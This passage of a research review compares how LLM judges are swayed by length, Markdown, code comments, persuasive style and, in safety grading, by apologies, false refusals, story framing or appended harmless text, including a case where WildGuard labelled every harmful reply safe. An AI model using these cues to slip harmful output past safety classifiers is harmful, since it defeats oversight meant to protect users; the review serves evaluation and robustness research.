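The large Markdown scores are consistent with the tiny length correlations, because a judge could choose Markdown every time and still show no correlation if the Markdown and prose answers were the same length. Norman and colleagues did not measure formatting.

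The two length columns are harder to reconcile, even after allowing for the failed expansions. One reason is that a gap in quality often outweighs a slight preference for length in ordinary pairs, while controlled pairs are meant to have no such gap. Opposite preferences can also cancel out in a correlation, so a judge that rewards padding in a technical explanation but penalizes rambling in a letter could end up near zero overall.

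Longer answers often contain more information, so a correlation of zero may not be the right target either. Without the correlation between length and human verdicts on the same pairs, it is hard to tell whether a judge with a correlation of 0.003 ignores length or undervalues the extra information in longer answers.

The correlations are also too small to rank the judges. With 2,391 pairs, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.02, nearly twice the largest value in the group. GPT-4o-mini's correlation of 0.0103 is more than three times GPT-4o's 0.0031, but the difference is not reliable evidence that length influences GPT-4o-mini more. It is slightly surprising that all 21 values are so close to zero, since chance alone would usually scatter them more widely. However, the judges all evaluated the same pairs, so their errors are not independent.

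In this comparison, length explains very little of the variation in the judges' verdicts on ordinary answers with standard instructions. Someone who deliberately pads an answer, or trains a model to do so, might still benefit.

### Comments and variable names in code

Researchers can separate style from substance more cleanly in code, because they can change how a program looks without changing what it does. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected 200 beginner-level problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. They removed all the original comments, then asked eight judges whether each program was correct, before and after adding one of six cues.

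Two of the cues are similar to changes in length and formatting. One replaces the variable names with strings of 24 random letters, and the other adds a function that the program never uses. The remaining cues are comments in the code that claim an expert or a beginner wrote it, call it "correct code", or misdescribe the task it performs.

All eight judges were susceptible. Here is how GPT-4o's accuracy on Java programs changed:

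| Version of the program | Accuracy on correct programs | Accuracy on incorrect programs | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.5% | 63.3% | 74.9% |
| With the comment "correct code" | 91.8% | 51.0% | 71.4% |
| With a false description of the task | 59.8% | 78.5% | 69.2% |

The comment "correct code" makes GPT-4o more likely to accept a program, whether or not it is correct. Accuracy rises on correct programs but falls by 12.3 percentage points on incorrect ones, so the 3.5-point drop in average accuracy understates the comment's influence.

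Whether GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash is more susceptible depends on the cue. The figures here are absolute changes in accuracy, averaged over C++, Python, Java and JavaScript. Random variable names changed GPT-4o's accuracy by 3.5 points and Gemini's by 5.6. The "correct code" comment changed both by about 9 points. A false description of the task changed GPT-4o's by 20.8 points and Gemini's by 12.1. However, a false description is more than a matter of style, because a judge could reasonably take a comment as evidence of what the programmer intended.

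Adding an unused function to C++ and Python programs made GPT-4o somewhat more likely to call a program incorrect, and Gemini somewhat more likely to call it correct. Moon and colleagues also tried variable names of different lengths. Two-character names were enough to make judges more favourable, and longer names increased the effect, though the length of a name is probably not a sensible guide to whether a program works.

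Moon and colleagues conclude that a larger model is not necessarily more robust. Their eight judges include a larger and a smaller model from each of three families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 with 70 and 8 billion parameters, and CodeLlama, which is specialised for programming, with 34 and 7 billion. All the judges reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, and telling them to write test cases first did not remove the biases.

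### Judges that score everything alike

A judge can also seem unaffected by style because it barely distinguishes between answers. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) designed their test in *Style Wins, Substance Loses* to expose this. They used DeepSeek-V3 to produce 15 variants of each of 600 research ideas from papers at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR.

Some variants change only the presentation, for example by adding grand claims about the future or using a more confident tone. Others change the substance. A "hollow" variant keeps the persuasive language but removes the support for the idea, a "flawed" one contains weak logic, and an "enriched" one adds information. A judge scores every variant separately.

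Their Style Bias Index compares a styled variant and a neutral paraphrase with a plain version of the idea:

Style Bias Index = average of |(styled score − plain score) − (paraphrase score − plain score)|

The plain score cancels out, so the index is the average absolute difference between the scores of the styled variant and the paraphrase. Ji and colleagues point out that a judge that gave every idea seven out of ten would have a perfect index of zero. They therefore also record how often a judge gives a higher score to the variant with better substance, and how often it does so when the weaker variant has the more persuasive style.

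Ordinary judges had an index of 0.566. They scored the variant with better substance higher in 50.4% of comparisons, and in 55.4% when style favoured the weaker one. Equal scores count as failures, so a rate near 50% is not quite equivalent to guessing at random. The rates are still low, given that DeepSeek-V3 was used to remove or damage the substance of many of the weaker variants.

The index can make a larger judge look more biased than a small one that ranks ideas no better. Suppose the small judge gives nearly all ideas a six or seven, while the larger one uses the whole scale. If style accounts for the same fraction of the variation in both judges' scores, the larger one will have the higher index. Random variation in a judge's scores also raises the index, because taking absolute values prevents positive and negative differences from cancelling.

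Ji and colleagues then kept the same judge but changed the information it received. They trained a separate model, called an extractor, to identify the style of each idea, estimate how far that style departs from neutral writing and write guidance for the judge on what to disregard. The index fell only slightly, from 0.566 to 0.501, but the judge now favoured the variant with better substance in 75.9% of comparisons, and in 89.9% of those where the weaker variant had the more persuasive style.

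These gains didn't require a larger judge, but some of them probably come from the extractor doing part of the judging, because its signal can indicate whether a change is stylistic or substantive. That would also explain why the judge became much better at recognising substance while its scores remained almost as sensitive to style.

For someone choosing a few ideas to fund or test, the order of the scores matters more than their exact values. Ji and colleagues found that restyling moved ideas into and out of the top of the ranking. An idea could miss the shortlist because another idea's description sounded more visionary.

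### Larger and smaller models from the same family

Most of these comparisons are between models from different companies. Such models also differ in their training text, the human preference data used to train them and how their developers trained them to write. If Claude Sonnet 4 penalizes elaboration and Llama 3.3 70B doesn't, the difference may have nothing to do with size. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally don't publish their models' parameter counts, so outsiders can't confidently rank them by size.

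A strong judge isn't always a large one, either. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, which measures 12 biases, including length, authority and sentiment. It found severe biases in most judges and concluded that the problem is widespread regardless of the underlying model's capability. Its two examples of strong judges that remain highly susceptible are Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a specialised reward model with only 8 billion parameters. The finding is good evidence that an accurate judge can still be biased, but little evidence of how bias changes as a judge gets larger.

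Comparing models from the same family removes some of these differences. The table below uses Norman and colleagues' results for five pairs and treats the more expensive model in each pair as the larger. Accuracy is Cohen's κ on JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with objectively correct answers. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Position bias is how far the first answer's share of wins is from 50%, so 0.05 means the first answer won 45% or 55% of comparisons. Each cell lists the larger model first.

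| Models | Accuracy (κ) | Position bias | Length correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / GPT-4o-mini | 0.309 / 0.325 | 0.045 / 0.047 | 0.0031 / 0.0103 |
| GPT-4.1 / GPT-4.1-mini | 0.487 / 0.466 | 0.053 / 0.050 | 0.0026 / 0.0045 |
| GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 0.606 / 0.372 | 0.083 / 0.013 | 0.0018 / 0.0046 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro / Flash | 0.603 / 0.578 | 0.002 / 0.125 | 0.0025 / 0.0009 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Sonnet 4.6 | 0.875 / 0.782 | 0.004 / 0.015 | 0.0032 / 0.0034 |

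The larger model has the lower length correlation in four of the five pairs, but all the differences are well within the margin of error. Position bias is more informative because it varies more. Answer order, like style, is irrelevant to quality, so position bias gives some idea of whether larger models are generally harder to sway. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position bias, while Flash had a severe one. The pattern reversed for GPT-5.4, which had more than six times the position bias of GPT-5.4-mini despite being far more accurate.

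Accuracy and bias also rose together over time in the three full-sized OpenAI models. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, κ roughly doubled from 0.309 to 0.606, while position bias rose from 0.045 to 0.083. Norman and colleagues still find that position bias was generally lower among frontier and reasoning models than among small and cheap ones, though with large exceptions.

The controlled formatting test includes one pair of models from the same family, and the larger model was no less swayed by Markdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76 for Markdown and Flash scored +0.72. Because the two versions of each answer had the same content, Pro's better judgement of content could do little to offset a preference for style. The similar scores are consistent with both models having learned the same preference for Markdown in training, or with both responding to a real gain in readability. They don't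 fit well with the idea that judges use Markdown mainly as a substitute for assessing quality, since Pro should then rely on it less. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from one pair of models and 50 questions.

Even models from the same family can differ in more than size. A developer may train the smaller model on answers written by the larger one, which could pass on the larger model's preferences, or may train the two on different data. The preference models in *WorldPM* come closer to isolating size because one team trained them all on the same kind of data. The larger ones tended to be less swayed by length. Size may therefore help modestly when training stays the same, but differences in training could easily hide that benefit among commercial judges. Such differences also complicate comparisons of judges on harmful content.

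Eight of the 21 judges in Norman and colleagues' study came out in 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The researchers switched off reasoning in GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and five other models, so the results for those seven models may not hold when they reason before judging. The judges in the controlled Markdown test all came out in 2024 or 2025. Neither study tests how models released after March 2026 respond to padding or formatting.

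## Larger and smaller judges compared on harmful content

Chat models often refuse dangerous requests with an apology, so a judge can come to treat an apology as a sign of safety, much as it can treat length as a sign of completeness. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested whether this misleads judges of harm. They chose a larger and a smaller model from each of five families, plus a third model from the GPT-4 family, to examine the effect of size as well.

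Their 2,303 pairs of answers cover child sexual abuse material (half of the pairs), sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. They tested five cues: an apology, an invented authoritative source, a closing offer of further help, wordier phrasing, and the order of the two answers.

### An apology before unchanged harmful text

In one example, a user asks for ten tweets supporting the "chemtrails" conspiracy theory, which claims that aircraft secretly spray substances. The original answer supplies the tweets. The altered answer opens with "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" and then supplies the same tweets.

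In the tie test, the judge compares these two answers and should call them equally safe. The win-rate test adds the apology to one model's answers when the judge compares them with another model's.

The table lists the larger model first. Positive scores mean that the judge favours the apology.

| Judges | Tie test | Win-rate shift (points) | Agreement with human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B / 8B | 66 / 48 | 6 / 12 | 71% / 66% |
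| Claude 3 Sonnet / Haiku | 46 / 67 | 4 / 10 | 70% / 66% |
| GPT-4 Turbo / GPT-4o / GPT-4o mini | 97 / 83 / 76 | 15 / 13 / 12 | 67% / 68% / 69% |
| Mistral Large / Mistral 8x7B | 39 / 40 | 1 / 5 | 68% / 65% |
| Command R Plus / Command R | −2 / −49 | 1 / −8 | 62% / 62% |

GPT-4 Turbo's score of 97 means it called the apologetic version safer in nearly every comparison. Command R usually penalized the apology. Larger models had no clear advantage in the tie test. The larger model was clearly less swayed in two families and more swayed in two others, and the two Mistral models were almost equally swayed.

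The larger models generally did better on the more realistic win-rate test. In four of the five families, they shifted at most half as much as the smaller ones. The GPT-4 family is the exception, but its three models differ by only three points. Five families are too few to settle whether size helps, because if it made no difference, the larger model would still do better in at least four of them about 19% of the time.

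Model family also made a large difference. GPT-4o mini had the smallest shift in its family, at 12 points, which equaled the largest shift in any other family. GPT-4 Turbo was slightly more swayed by apologies than Llama 3 8B, despite being much more capable.

### Why the two tests can disagree

Llama 3 70B favoured the apology more often than the 8B model in the tie test, yet its win-rate shift was half as large. Both can be true because the tie test measures how consistently a judge prefers the cue, and even a weak preference can be consistent. For example, a judge that marks answers out of ten might add a tenth of a point for an apology. If it never called a tie, it would choose the apologetic copy every time and score 100. On ordinary pairs, a tenth of a point would seldom change the verdict.

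The larger Llama model may therefore give apologies less credit than the 8B model does, but more consistently. Or it may give them just as much credit while leaving a wider gap between its scores for safe and unsafe answers, like Judge R in the invented example. It agrees more with human raters, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first. Either way, it would distort a ranking of models less than the 8B model would.

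Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that training small models on the output of large ones may reinforce an association between certain phrases and safety. This could explain why the smaller model usually shifted more, but they did not test this explanation.

### Order, invented sources and length

The paper's main conclusion, that larger models are not consistently more robust, covers all five cues, but much of its support comes from the order of the answers. These are the win-rate shifts for the other four cues, again with the larger model first. Under "Order", a positive number means the judge favours the first answer.

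| Judges | Order | Invented source | Wordier phrasing | Closing offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B / 8B | 18 / 4 | 0 / −1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / −1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet / Haiku | −16 / −29 | 0 / −5 | 0 / −1 | −1 / 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo / GPT-4o / GPT-4o mini | −4 / −15 / −23 | −3 / −7 / −5 | −1 / −1 / −1 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Mistral Large / Mistral 8x7B | −12 / −1 | −5 / −5 | −1 / −2 | 0 / 2 |
| Command R Plus / Command R | 13 / 0 | −1 / −8 | 0 / −1 | 0 / 0 |

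Order had the largest influence, and it affected the smaller model less in three of the five families. The invented source had a weaker influence, and no judge favored an answer because of it. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant see no obvious relationship between model size and the effect of this cue, but the larger model shifted less in three families. Both sizes shifted equally in a fourth, and the results were inconsistent among the GPT-4 models.

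The larger model tended to shift less than the smaller one in response to the two cues in the text that noticeably moved win rates, but not in response to answer order. This difference matters in practice because swapping the answers corrects for order but not for the effect of an apology.

In the win-rate test, wordier phrasing shifted no judge by more than about two points. In the tie test, most judges that reacted to it preferred the shorter text, most strongly GPT-4 Turbo (−25) and Mistral 8x7B (−22). That preference may be partly justified. In the chemtrail example, the rewrite was meant to keep the meaning but changed "clear" evidence to "irrefutable" evidence, and a judge could reasonably consider the more emphatic misinformation slightly less safe.

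Command R wrote all the wordier versions and was also one of the judges, so it may have favoured its own phrasing. In the tie test, it scored +8 for the wordier versions, the joint highest score with Llama 3 70B. Command R Plus, a related model, scored zero.

### Agreement with human raters

Larger models generally agreed more with the human raters, by three to five percentage points in the Llama, Claude and Mistral families. The two Command R models had the same level of agreement, and among the GPT-4 models agreement fell slightly with size.

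Judges that agreed more with people were not reliably better at resisting apologies. Command R Plus tied for the lowest agreement, at 62%, but barely reacted to the apology in either test. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people more often and reacted the most in both. Across the 11 judges, the correlation between human agreement and the absolute size of the apology shift is only about 0.15, with slightly larger shifts among the judges that agreed more. A developer who chose a judge by its agreement with people would have learned almost nothing about how much apologies sway it.

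Command R Plus shifted by 13 points towards the first answer on ordinary pairs. A judge that called nearly everything a tie would not favour either position, so that habit does not explain how Command R Plus passed the tie test.

Some of the disagreement between the judges and the human raters probably comes from different definitions of safety. The raters had specialist training and a detailed rubric, while the judges had a short instruction and a few worked examples. Every judge agreed with the raters on fewer than 60% of the self-harm pairs.

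Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also combined judges into panels that decided by majority vote. A panel of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B was less swayed than a panel of all the larger models, though apologies and order still affected it. They picked those three models partly because the models' biases pointed in opposite directions. Because they used the same tests to choose the panel and to evaluate it, the advantage might be smaller on new data.

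The study is limited as evidence about today's judges. All 11 models date from late 2023 or 2024, and none wrote out any reasoning because the prompt told them to give only their choice. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that reasoning step by step might help a judge ignore the cues, but they did not test this.

### Newer judges and false refusals

Few later studies repeat the size comparison. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) notes that evaluations of open models of different sizes are still scarce. However, a newer study tests something very close to the apology.

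In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) took 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals from a public collection of attempts to make models break their safety rules. They added fixed sentences before or after each reply without changing the reply. One addition was a false refusal, with an apology and a statement declining to help, followed by an introduction to the harmful text as purely hypothetical. Another presented the text as material for an accredited university course. Each judge saw one reply at a time and labelled it safe or unsafe.

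The table shows how often a correct "unsafe" verdict changed to "safe". The last column shows how often the judge disagreed with itself over three runs on the same input.

| Judge | False refusal | University course | Disagreement with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, general instructions | 19.9% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, instructions to grade content only | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
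| Qwen-Plus | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

GPT-4o mini is the only model in both studies, and apologetic language swayed it in both. Claude 3 Haiku was also highly susceptible in the earlier study, but the false refusal in the newer study hardly affected Claude Haiku 4.5. The experiments differ too much to measure the improvement, but the newer result shows that a judge can resist a false refusal without being its company's largest model.

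Reasoning wasn't necessary for stability either. The safety classifier gpt-oss-safeguard-20b could reason before answering, and style barely changed its verdicts. But Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen-Plus were just as stable with a limit of 16 tokens, enough for little more than the verdict. The classifier was also trained specifically to judge safety, so its stability may come from that training.

The clearest improvement in the study came from changing the instructions to GPT-4o mini. The general version already included a warning that a refusal followed by harmful detail is unsafe. A shorter version instructed the judge to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and look only for harmful content it could identify. The false refusal flipped 19.9% of verdicts under the general version and 1.7% under the shorter one. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* likewise found that a specialised rubric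 beat reasoning on safety items.

A false refusal may not be purely a style cue, since it adds a statement about what the reply is doing. Zhou and colleagues therefore report separately on additions that change only the tone, such as a disclaimer or a moralising ending. These flipped just 2.1% of GPT-4o mini's verdicts under the general instructions and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. Some additions helped a judge catch harm it had missed. When a disclaimer was added, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected ten verdicts from "safe" to "unsafe" and changed none from "unsafe" to "safe".

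With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the false refusal flipped 39% of verdicts on replies from Vicuna-13B, an older open model, but 8% on those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It flipped none of the 17 malware and hacking cases. Zhou and colleagues suggest that judges recognise harmful code more reliably than harmful prose, and that an extra sentence blends more easily into prose. They tested no frontier-scale judges and no pairs of larger and smaller judges, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of size.

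### Specialised safety judges

Llama Guard 4's errors show that training a model to detect harm doesn't necessarily protect it from style cues. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in four earlier safety judges. They had a language model rewrite replies as bullet points, news reports or stories, then asked people to relabel the rewritten replies. The human labels barely changed.

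The storytelling style made three of the four judges miss more harmful replies. The miss rate rose from 12% to 36% for HarmBench's classifier, from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard. For LLaMA Guard 3, it fell from 4% to 2%. Each rate comes from 50 harmful replies, so LLaMA Guard's change amounts to one reply. Bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four.

HarmBench's classifier has 13 billion parameters, compared with 9 billion for ShieldGemma and 8 billion for LLaMA Guard 3, yet stories increased its miss rate the most. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the classifier is built on an older model than LLaMA Guard 3 and was trained differently.

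WildGuard was the most accurate of the four judges on the original replies, at 93%, but it labelled every harmful reply safe when Eiras and colleagues appended a long harmless answer to each reply. This attack added content as well as changing the presentation, but it left the harmful text in place.

### Reworded policies and a frontier judge

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, the newest comparison with a frontier-scale judge, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) changed the safety policy instead of the text being judged. They gave judges records of AI agents' actions and asked whether each agent had complied with a written policy. They then reworded the policy in ways that three human annotators agreed preserved its meaning.

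Rewording changed between 1.1% and 7.6% of verdicts by four small judges, after subtracting the flips that occur when the same prompt is run again. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier-scale model from OpenAI, the figure was −0.8%, so rewording had no detectable influence. But the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the steadiest of the four small judges, was also close to zero at 1.1%. Under a second policy, it was the least steady of the four, so a good result under one policy may not carry over to another. Weng and colleagues also acknowledge that one frontier judge can't establish a trend with capability.

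They also warn that 31% of GPT-5.6 Sol's flips were "unreasonable", meaning they occurred on clear cases after a rewording that kept the policy's meaning. But this looks like ordinary run-to-run variation, since GPT-5.6 Sol flipped no more often after rewording than on repeated runs. Half of the cases in their main ASSEBench sample were clear, and three of the five kinds of rewording preserved the meaning, so if flips were spread evenly over a sample like that, 1/2 × 3/5, or 30%, would count as unreasonable. The 31% suggests that this variation was about as common on clear cases as on ambiguous ones, which is still a weakness in a judge.

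A judge should also change its verdicts when the policy really changes. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 reasoning and non-reasoning judges of various sizes, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One altered policy classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classed even neutral information about a sensitive topic as unsafe. On a multilingual set of prompts, these changes should have altered more than 15% of verdicts, but the judges altered only about 5% on average.

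When Alloula and colleagues replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed all mention of safety, the judges followed the altered policies more than twice as well. The judges could evidently apply the altered rules, but under the original wording they kept using the concept of safety learned in training. A judge's accuracy did not predict how readily it adapted.

These results may differ from GPT-4o mini's large improvement under shorter instructions because those instructions asked it to apply a familiar idea of harm more strictly, while the altered policies asked judges to abandon that idea. If so, developers can more easily get a judge to ignore apologies than to adopt an unusual definition of harm.

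### Moral dilemmas and reasoning models

Judges also assess everyday wrongdoing, about which people often disagree. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Four ordinary models decided who was at fault, before and after edits meant to preserve the conflict.

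Minor edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, no more than the variation between repeated runs. Retelling the story from a different point of view, without the forum's slang, flipped 24.3%. Some of these changes may not be errors, because a narrator's voice can convey something about the narrator. Adding the sentence "I don't think I did anything wrong here" made judges slightly more likely to blame the person who wrote it.

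van Nuenen and Sachdeva then tested four models that reason at length: o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and Claude with extended thinking. They changed the set-up of the task, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict or by moving the instructions to a different part of the prompt. The reasoning models changed 19.4% of their verdicts overall. Between similar set-ups, the ordinary models had changed about 22–28%. The gap is too small to credit to reasoning with any confidence, because the two groups contain different models and the figures come from different samples of dilemmas.

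The models' verdicts were less consistent where their written reasoning looked more careful. On dilemmas where the models rechecked their conclusions under all three set-ups, their verdicts agreed across the set-ups 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% where they did no rechecking. Different models tended to recheck the same dilemmas, which suggests that those dilemmas were hard to decide and that the rechecking probably didn't cause the disagreement.

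## The same model judging with and without reasoning

Comparing unrelated models, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva did, can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Comparing a matched pair, meaning two versions or modes of one model that differ mainly in whether they reason, avoids much of this problem.

Some models have a switch that turns reasoning on and off. Both modes use the same parameters and so share any preference for long answers learned in training, which means a difference in verdicts should come from the reasoning. In other matched pairs, a developer has trained one version of a base model for ordinary chat and another for long reasoning. The two versions share most of their knowledge, but a model also learns much of its style preference during this later training. If the reasoning version is more swayed by length, the cause could be its reasoning or a stronger learned preference for length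 (a higher λ in the earlier illustration).

Even switching off a model's thinking mode may not stop it from reasoning. *Thinking Inertia: LLMs Keep Thinking When Told Not To* (2026) examines what models, including Qwen3-4B, write before their answers when thinking is off. If a judge keeps reasoning with thinking off, comparing the two modes will understate the effect of reasoning.

### Qwen3 with thinking on and off

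In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues tested three small Qwen3 models (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters) with and without reasoning, using the same prompt for both. They used answer pairs from RewardBench, in which one answer is known to be better, and showed each pair in both orders. They also gave the non-reasoning judge other help, such as a rubric or solved examples.

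These are the accuracies of the 4B model. "Chat Hard" contains pairs that are difficult to tell apart, and "Reasoning" contains mathematics and code.

| Method | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 95.11% | 60.09% | 84.19% | 77.06% |
| No reasoning, seven solved examples | 94.27% | 69.41% | 91.69% | 79.15% |
| No reasoning, rubric | 93.16% | 68.86% | 95.34% | 78.52% |
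| Reasoning | 96.09% | 78.78% | 87.70% | 96.08% |

Reasoning helps most when a judge has something to work out. On Chat Hard, it changed 22.5% of all verdicts from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong. On ordinary chat, those figures were only 2.7% and 1.8%.

Reasoning raised the smallest (0.6B) judge's accuracy on ordinary chat from 64% to 83%, but left it below 50% on both Chat Hard and Safety, no better than guessing.

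Jayarao and colleagues tested the influence of length by having another model pad the worse answer in each pair, using items with checkable answers. The 4B judge's average score rose from 73.86 without reasoning to 83.48 with it. Jayarao and colleagues call this score "consistency" in the text but "accuracy" in the table caption, and the two readings lead to different conclusions.

If the score is accuracy, the reasoning judge's accuracy on Chat Hard was about seven points lower with padding (71.89) than without it (78.78), while the non-reasoning judge's was less than one point lower (59.45 compared with 60.09). However, the padded items are only a subset of the ordinary ones. On the mathematics and code items, the non-reasoning judge scored higher with padding (88.28) than on the full set without it (77.06), so the subset may be easier, or the padding may have made some wrong answers look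 worse.

If the score is consistency, the gain under padding can be compared with the gain in another of the paper's tests, which adds an irrelevant sentence about an assistant's volunteer work at an animal shelter. In the same two categories, reasoning raised average consistency by 9.6 points under padding and by 8.6 points, from 84.3 to 92.8, under the irrelevant sentence. Most of the improvement under padding could therefore come from a general increase in consistency that has little to do with length. Chat Hard alone shows some sign of an effect specific to length, because padding lowered consistency by 24.7 points more than the irrelevant sentence did without reasoning, and by 17.2 points more with it.

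Ordinary accuracy on Chat Hard rose by 18.7 points, about twice the average gain under padding. Like Judge R in the invented example, the reasoning judge may have kept more verdicts because its quality estimates were further apart. The study is good evidence that reasoning makes a small judge more accurate and steadier, but it doesn't show that length has less influence on its verdicts.

### Four pairs of siblings

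*Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared four pairs of larger open models. Each pair consists of two related models, one with reasoning and one without, rather than a single model with reasoning turned on and off. On RewardBench, the reasoning model was more accurate in every pair, by 1.4 to 3.9 points.

They then used two tests designed to make the wrong answer tempting. Each cell in the table lists the non-reasoning version before the reasoning version.

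| Pair | BiasBench | BiasBench items correct, out of 80 | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 81.25% / 65.00% | 65 / 52 | 76.49% / 79.00% |
| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 82.50% / 67.50% | 66 / 54 | 67.71% / 79.31% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct / Thinking | 81.25% / 77.50% | 65 / 62 | 59.25% / 83.07% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B Instruct / Thinking | 80.00% / 75.00% | 64 / 60 | 64.55% / 77.55% |

In all four comparisons, reasoning lowered the score on BiasBench and raised it on LLMBar. BiasBench is small, which limits how much weight its results can bear. *OffsetBias* (2024), which introduced the test, reports 160 judgments, consistent with 80 pairs judged in both orders. All eight of Huang and colleagues' scores are whole numbers out of 80, so they apparently recorded one verdict per pair.

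The reasoning versions therefore got 13, 12, 3 and 4 fewer items right. Chance is unlikely to explain the gaps of 13 and 12 items, but it could explain the other two. Even if the Qwen3-30B judges disagreed on only three items, and each disagreement was equally likely to favor either judge, all three would favor the same one a quarter of the time. For the four items that separate the Qwen3-Next judges, the figure is one in eight. If the researchers showed each pair of answers in only one order and did not balance the position of the correct answer, a preference for the first or second answer could also have affected the scores.

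### What BiasBench and LLMBar contain

Only some of BiasBench's six categories concern style. Huang and colleagues report accuracy by category for the two older pairs, and converting the percentages into item counts shows where the losses occurred.

| Category and the tempting wrong answer | Items | DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length: longer | 17 | 15 / 10 | 12 / 9 |
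| Concreteness: more specific detail | 14 | 13 / 10 | 14 / 11 |
| Content continuation: continues the user's text instead of following the instruction | 12 | 10 / 5 | 11 / 8 |
| Empty reference: invents material that the user forgot to include | 13 | 12 / 12 | 13 / 12 |
| Familiar knowledge: gives well-known information instead of what the user asked for | 12 | 7 / 7 | 7 / 7 |
| Nested instruction: obeys an instruction inside the material supplied | 12 | 8 / 8 | 9 / 7 |

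Length and concreteness are the categories closest to style cues. Of the 31 items in these categories, DeepSeek-R1 got 8 fewer right than DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B got 6 fewer right than Qwen2.5-32B. The headline drops of about 15 points therefore only partly reflect style, and that part comes from a handful of items.

BiasBench also has no version of each pair without the biasing feature, such as extra length, so a judge that picks the longer wrong answer may have missed the error rather than been swayed by length.

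*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) introduced LLMBar, which tests whether a judge notices that an answer did not do what the user asked. For many of its misleading pairs, the researchers found or wrote a request similar to the original but different from it, and used a model's answer to the new request as the wrong answer. In a subset called Neighbor, a stronger model wrote the wrong answer and a weaker model wrote the right one, so the wrong answer tends to look more polished.

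A judge that rereads the request can reject such an answer however polished it is. Huang and colleagues report that their reasoning judges repeatedly checked the evaluation instructions as they reasoned, which should help on LLMBar. But on Neighbor, where polish most clearly favours the wrong answer, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.1%, lower than DeepSeek-V3's 76.1%. The other reasoning model, QwQ-32B, also scored 70.1%, but this was higher than Qwen2.5-32B's 63.4%.

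The LLMBar results agree well with those for Qwen3-4B, partly because LLMBar pairs make up most of RewardBench's Chat Hard section. The main disagreement is between the results from BiasBench and those from Jayarao and colleagues' padding test.

### Why reasoning can hurt

Huang and colleagues suggest that a reasoning judge goes through a list of criteria and gives credit under each one. A long answer with many specifics can then earn credit for completeness and detail even if it gets the main thing wrong. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) supports this with an analysis of individual cases. Reasoning helped where a judge had to check steps, as in mathematics and code. It was mostly redundant where the better answer was obvious, and it sometimes hurt by introducing irrelevant considerations.

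This explanation fits the length and concreteness items, but not the content continuation items, where DeepSeek-R1 lost as many as it did on length. The wrong answer in those pairs fails to follow the instruction, which reasoning judges seemed good at noticing on LLMBar. Some other difference between DeepSeek-V3 and R1 is probably involved.

Differences in training may explain this. The four non-reasoning judges all scored between 80.0% and 82.5% on BiasBench. The older reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, scored 65.0% and 67.5%, while the newer Qwen3 reasoning models scored 77.5% and 75.0%. The smaller drop in the newer pairs suggests that how a developer trains a model to reason matters more than the fact that it reasons, although four pairs from two developers are too few to be sure.

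The two studies also used different tasks and model sizes. Jayarao and colleagues padded wrong answers to checkable questions, and their 4B judge made many errors without reasoning, so it had a lot of room to improve. The larger judges had less room, and judging facts better wouldn't necessarily stop them from rewarding detail for its own sake. Reasoning models seem to resist bias better on factual material than elsewhere, as Wang, Lou and colleagues also found with social cues.

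### Stated criteria and longer reasoning

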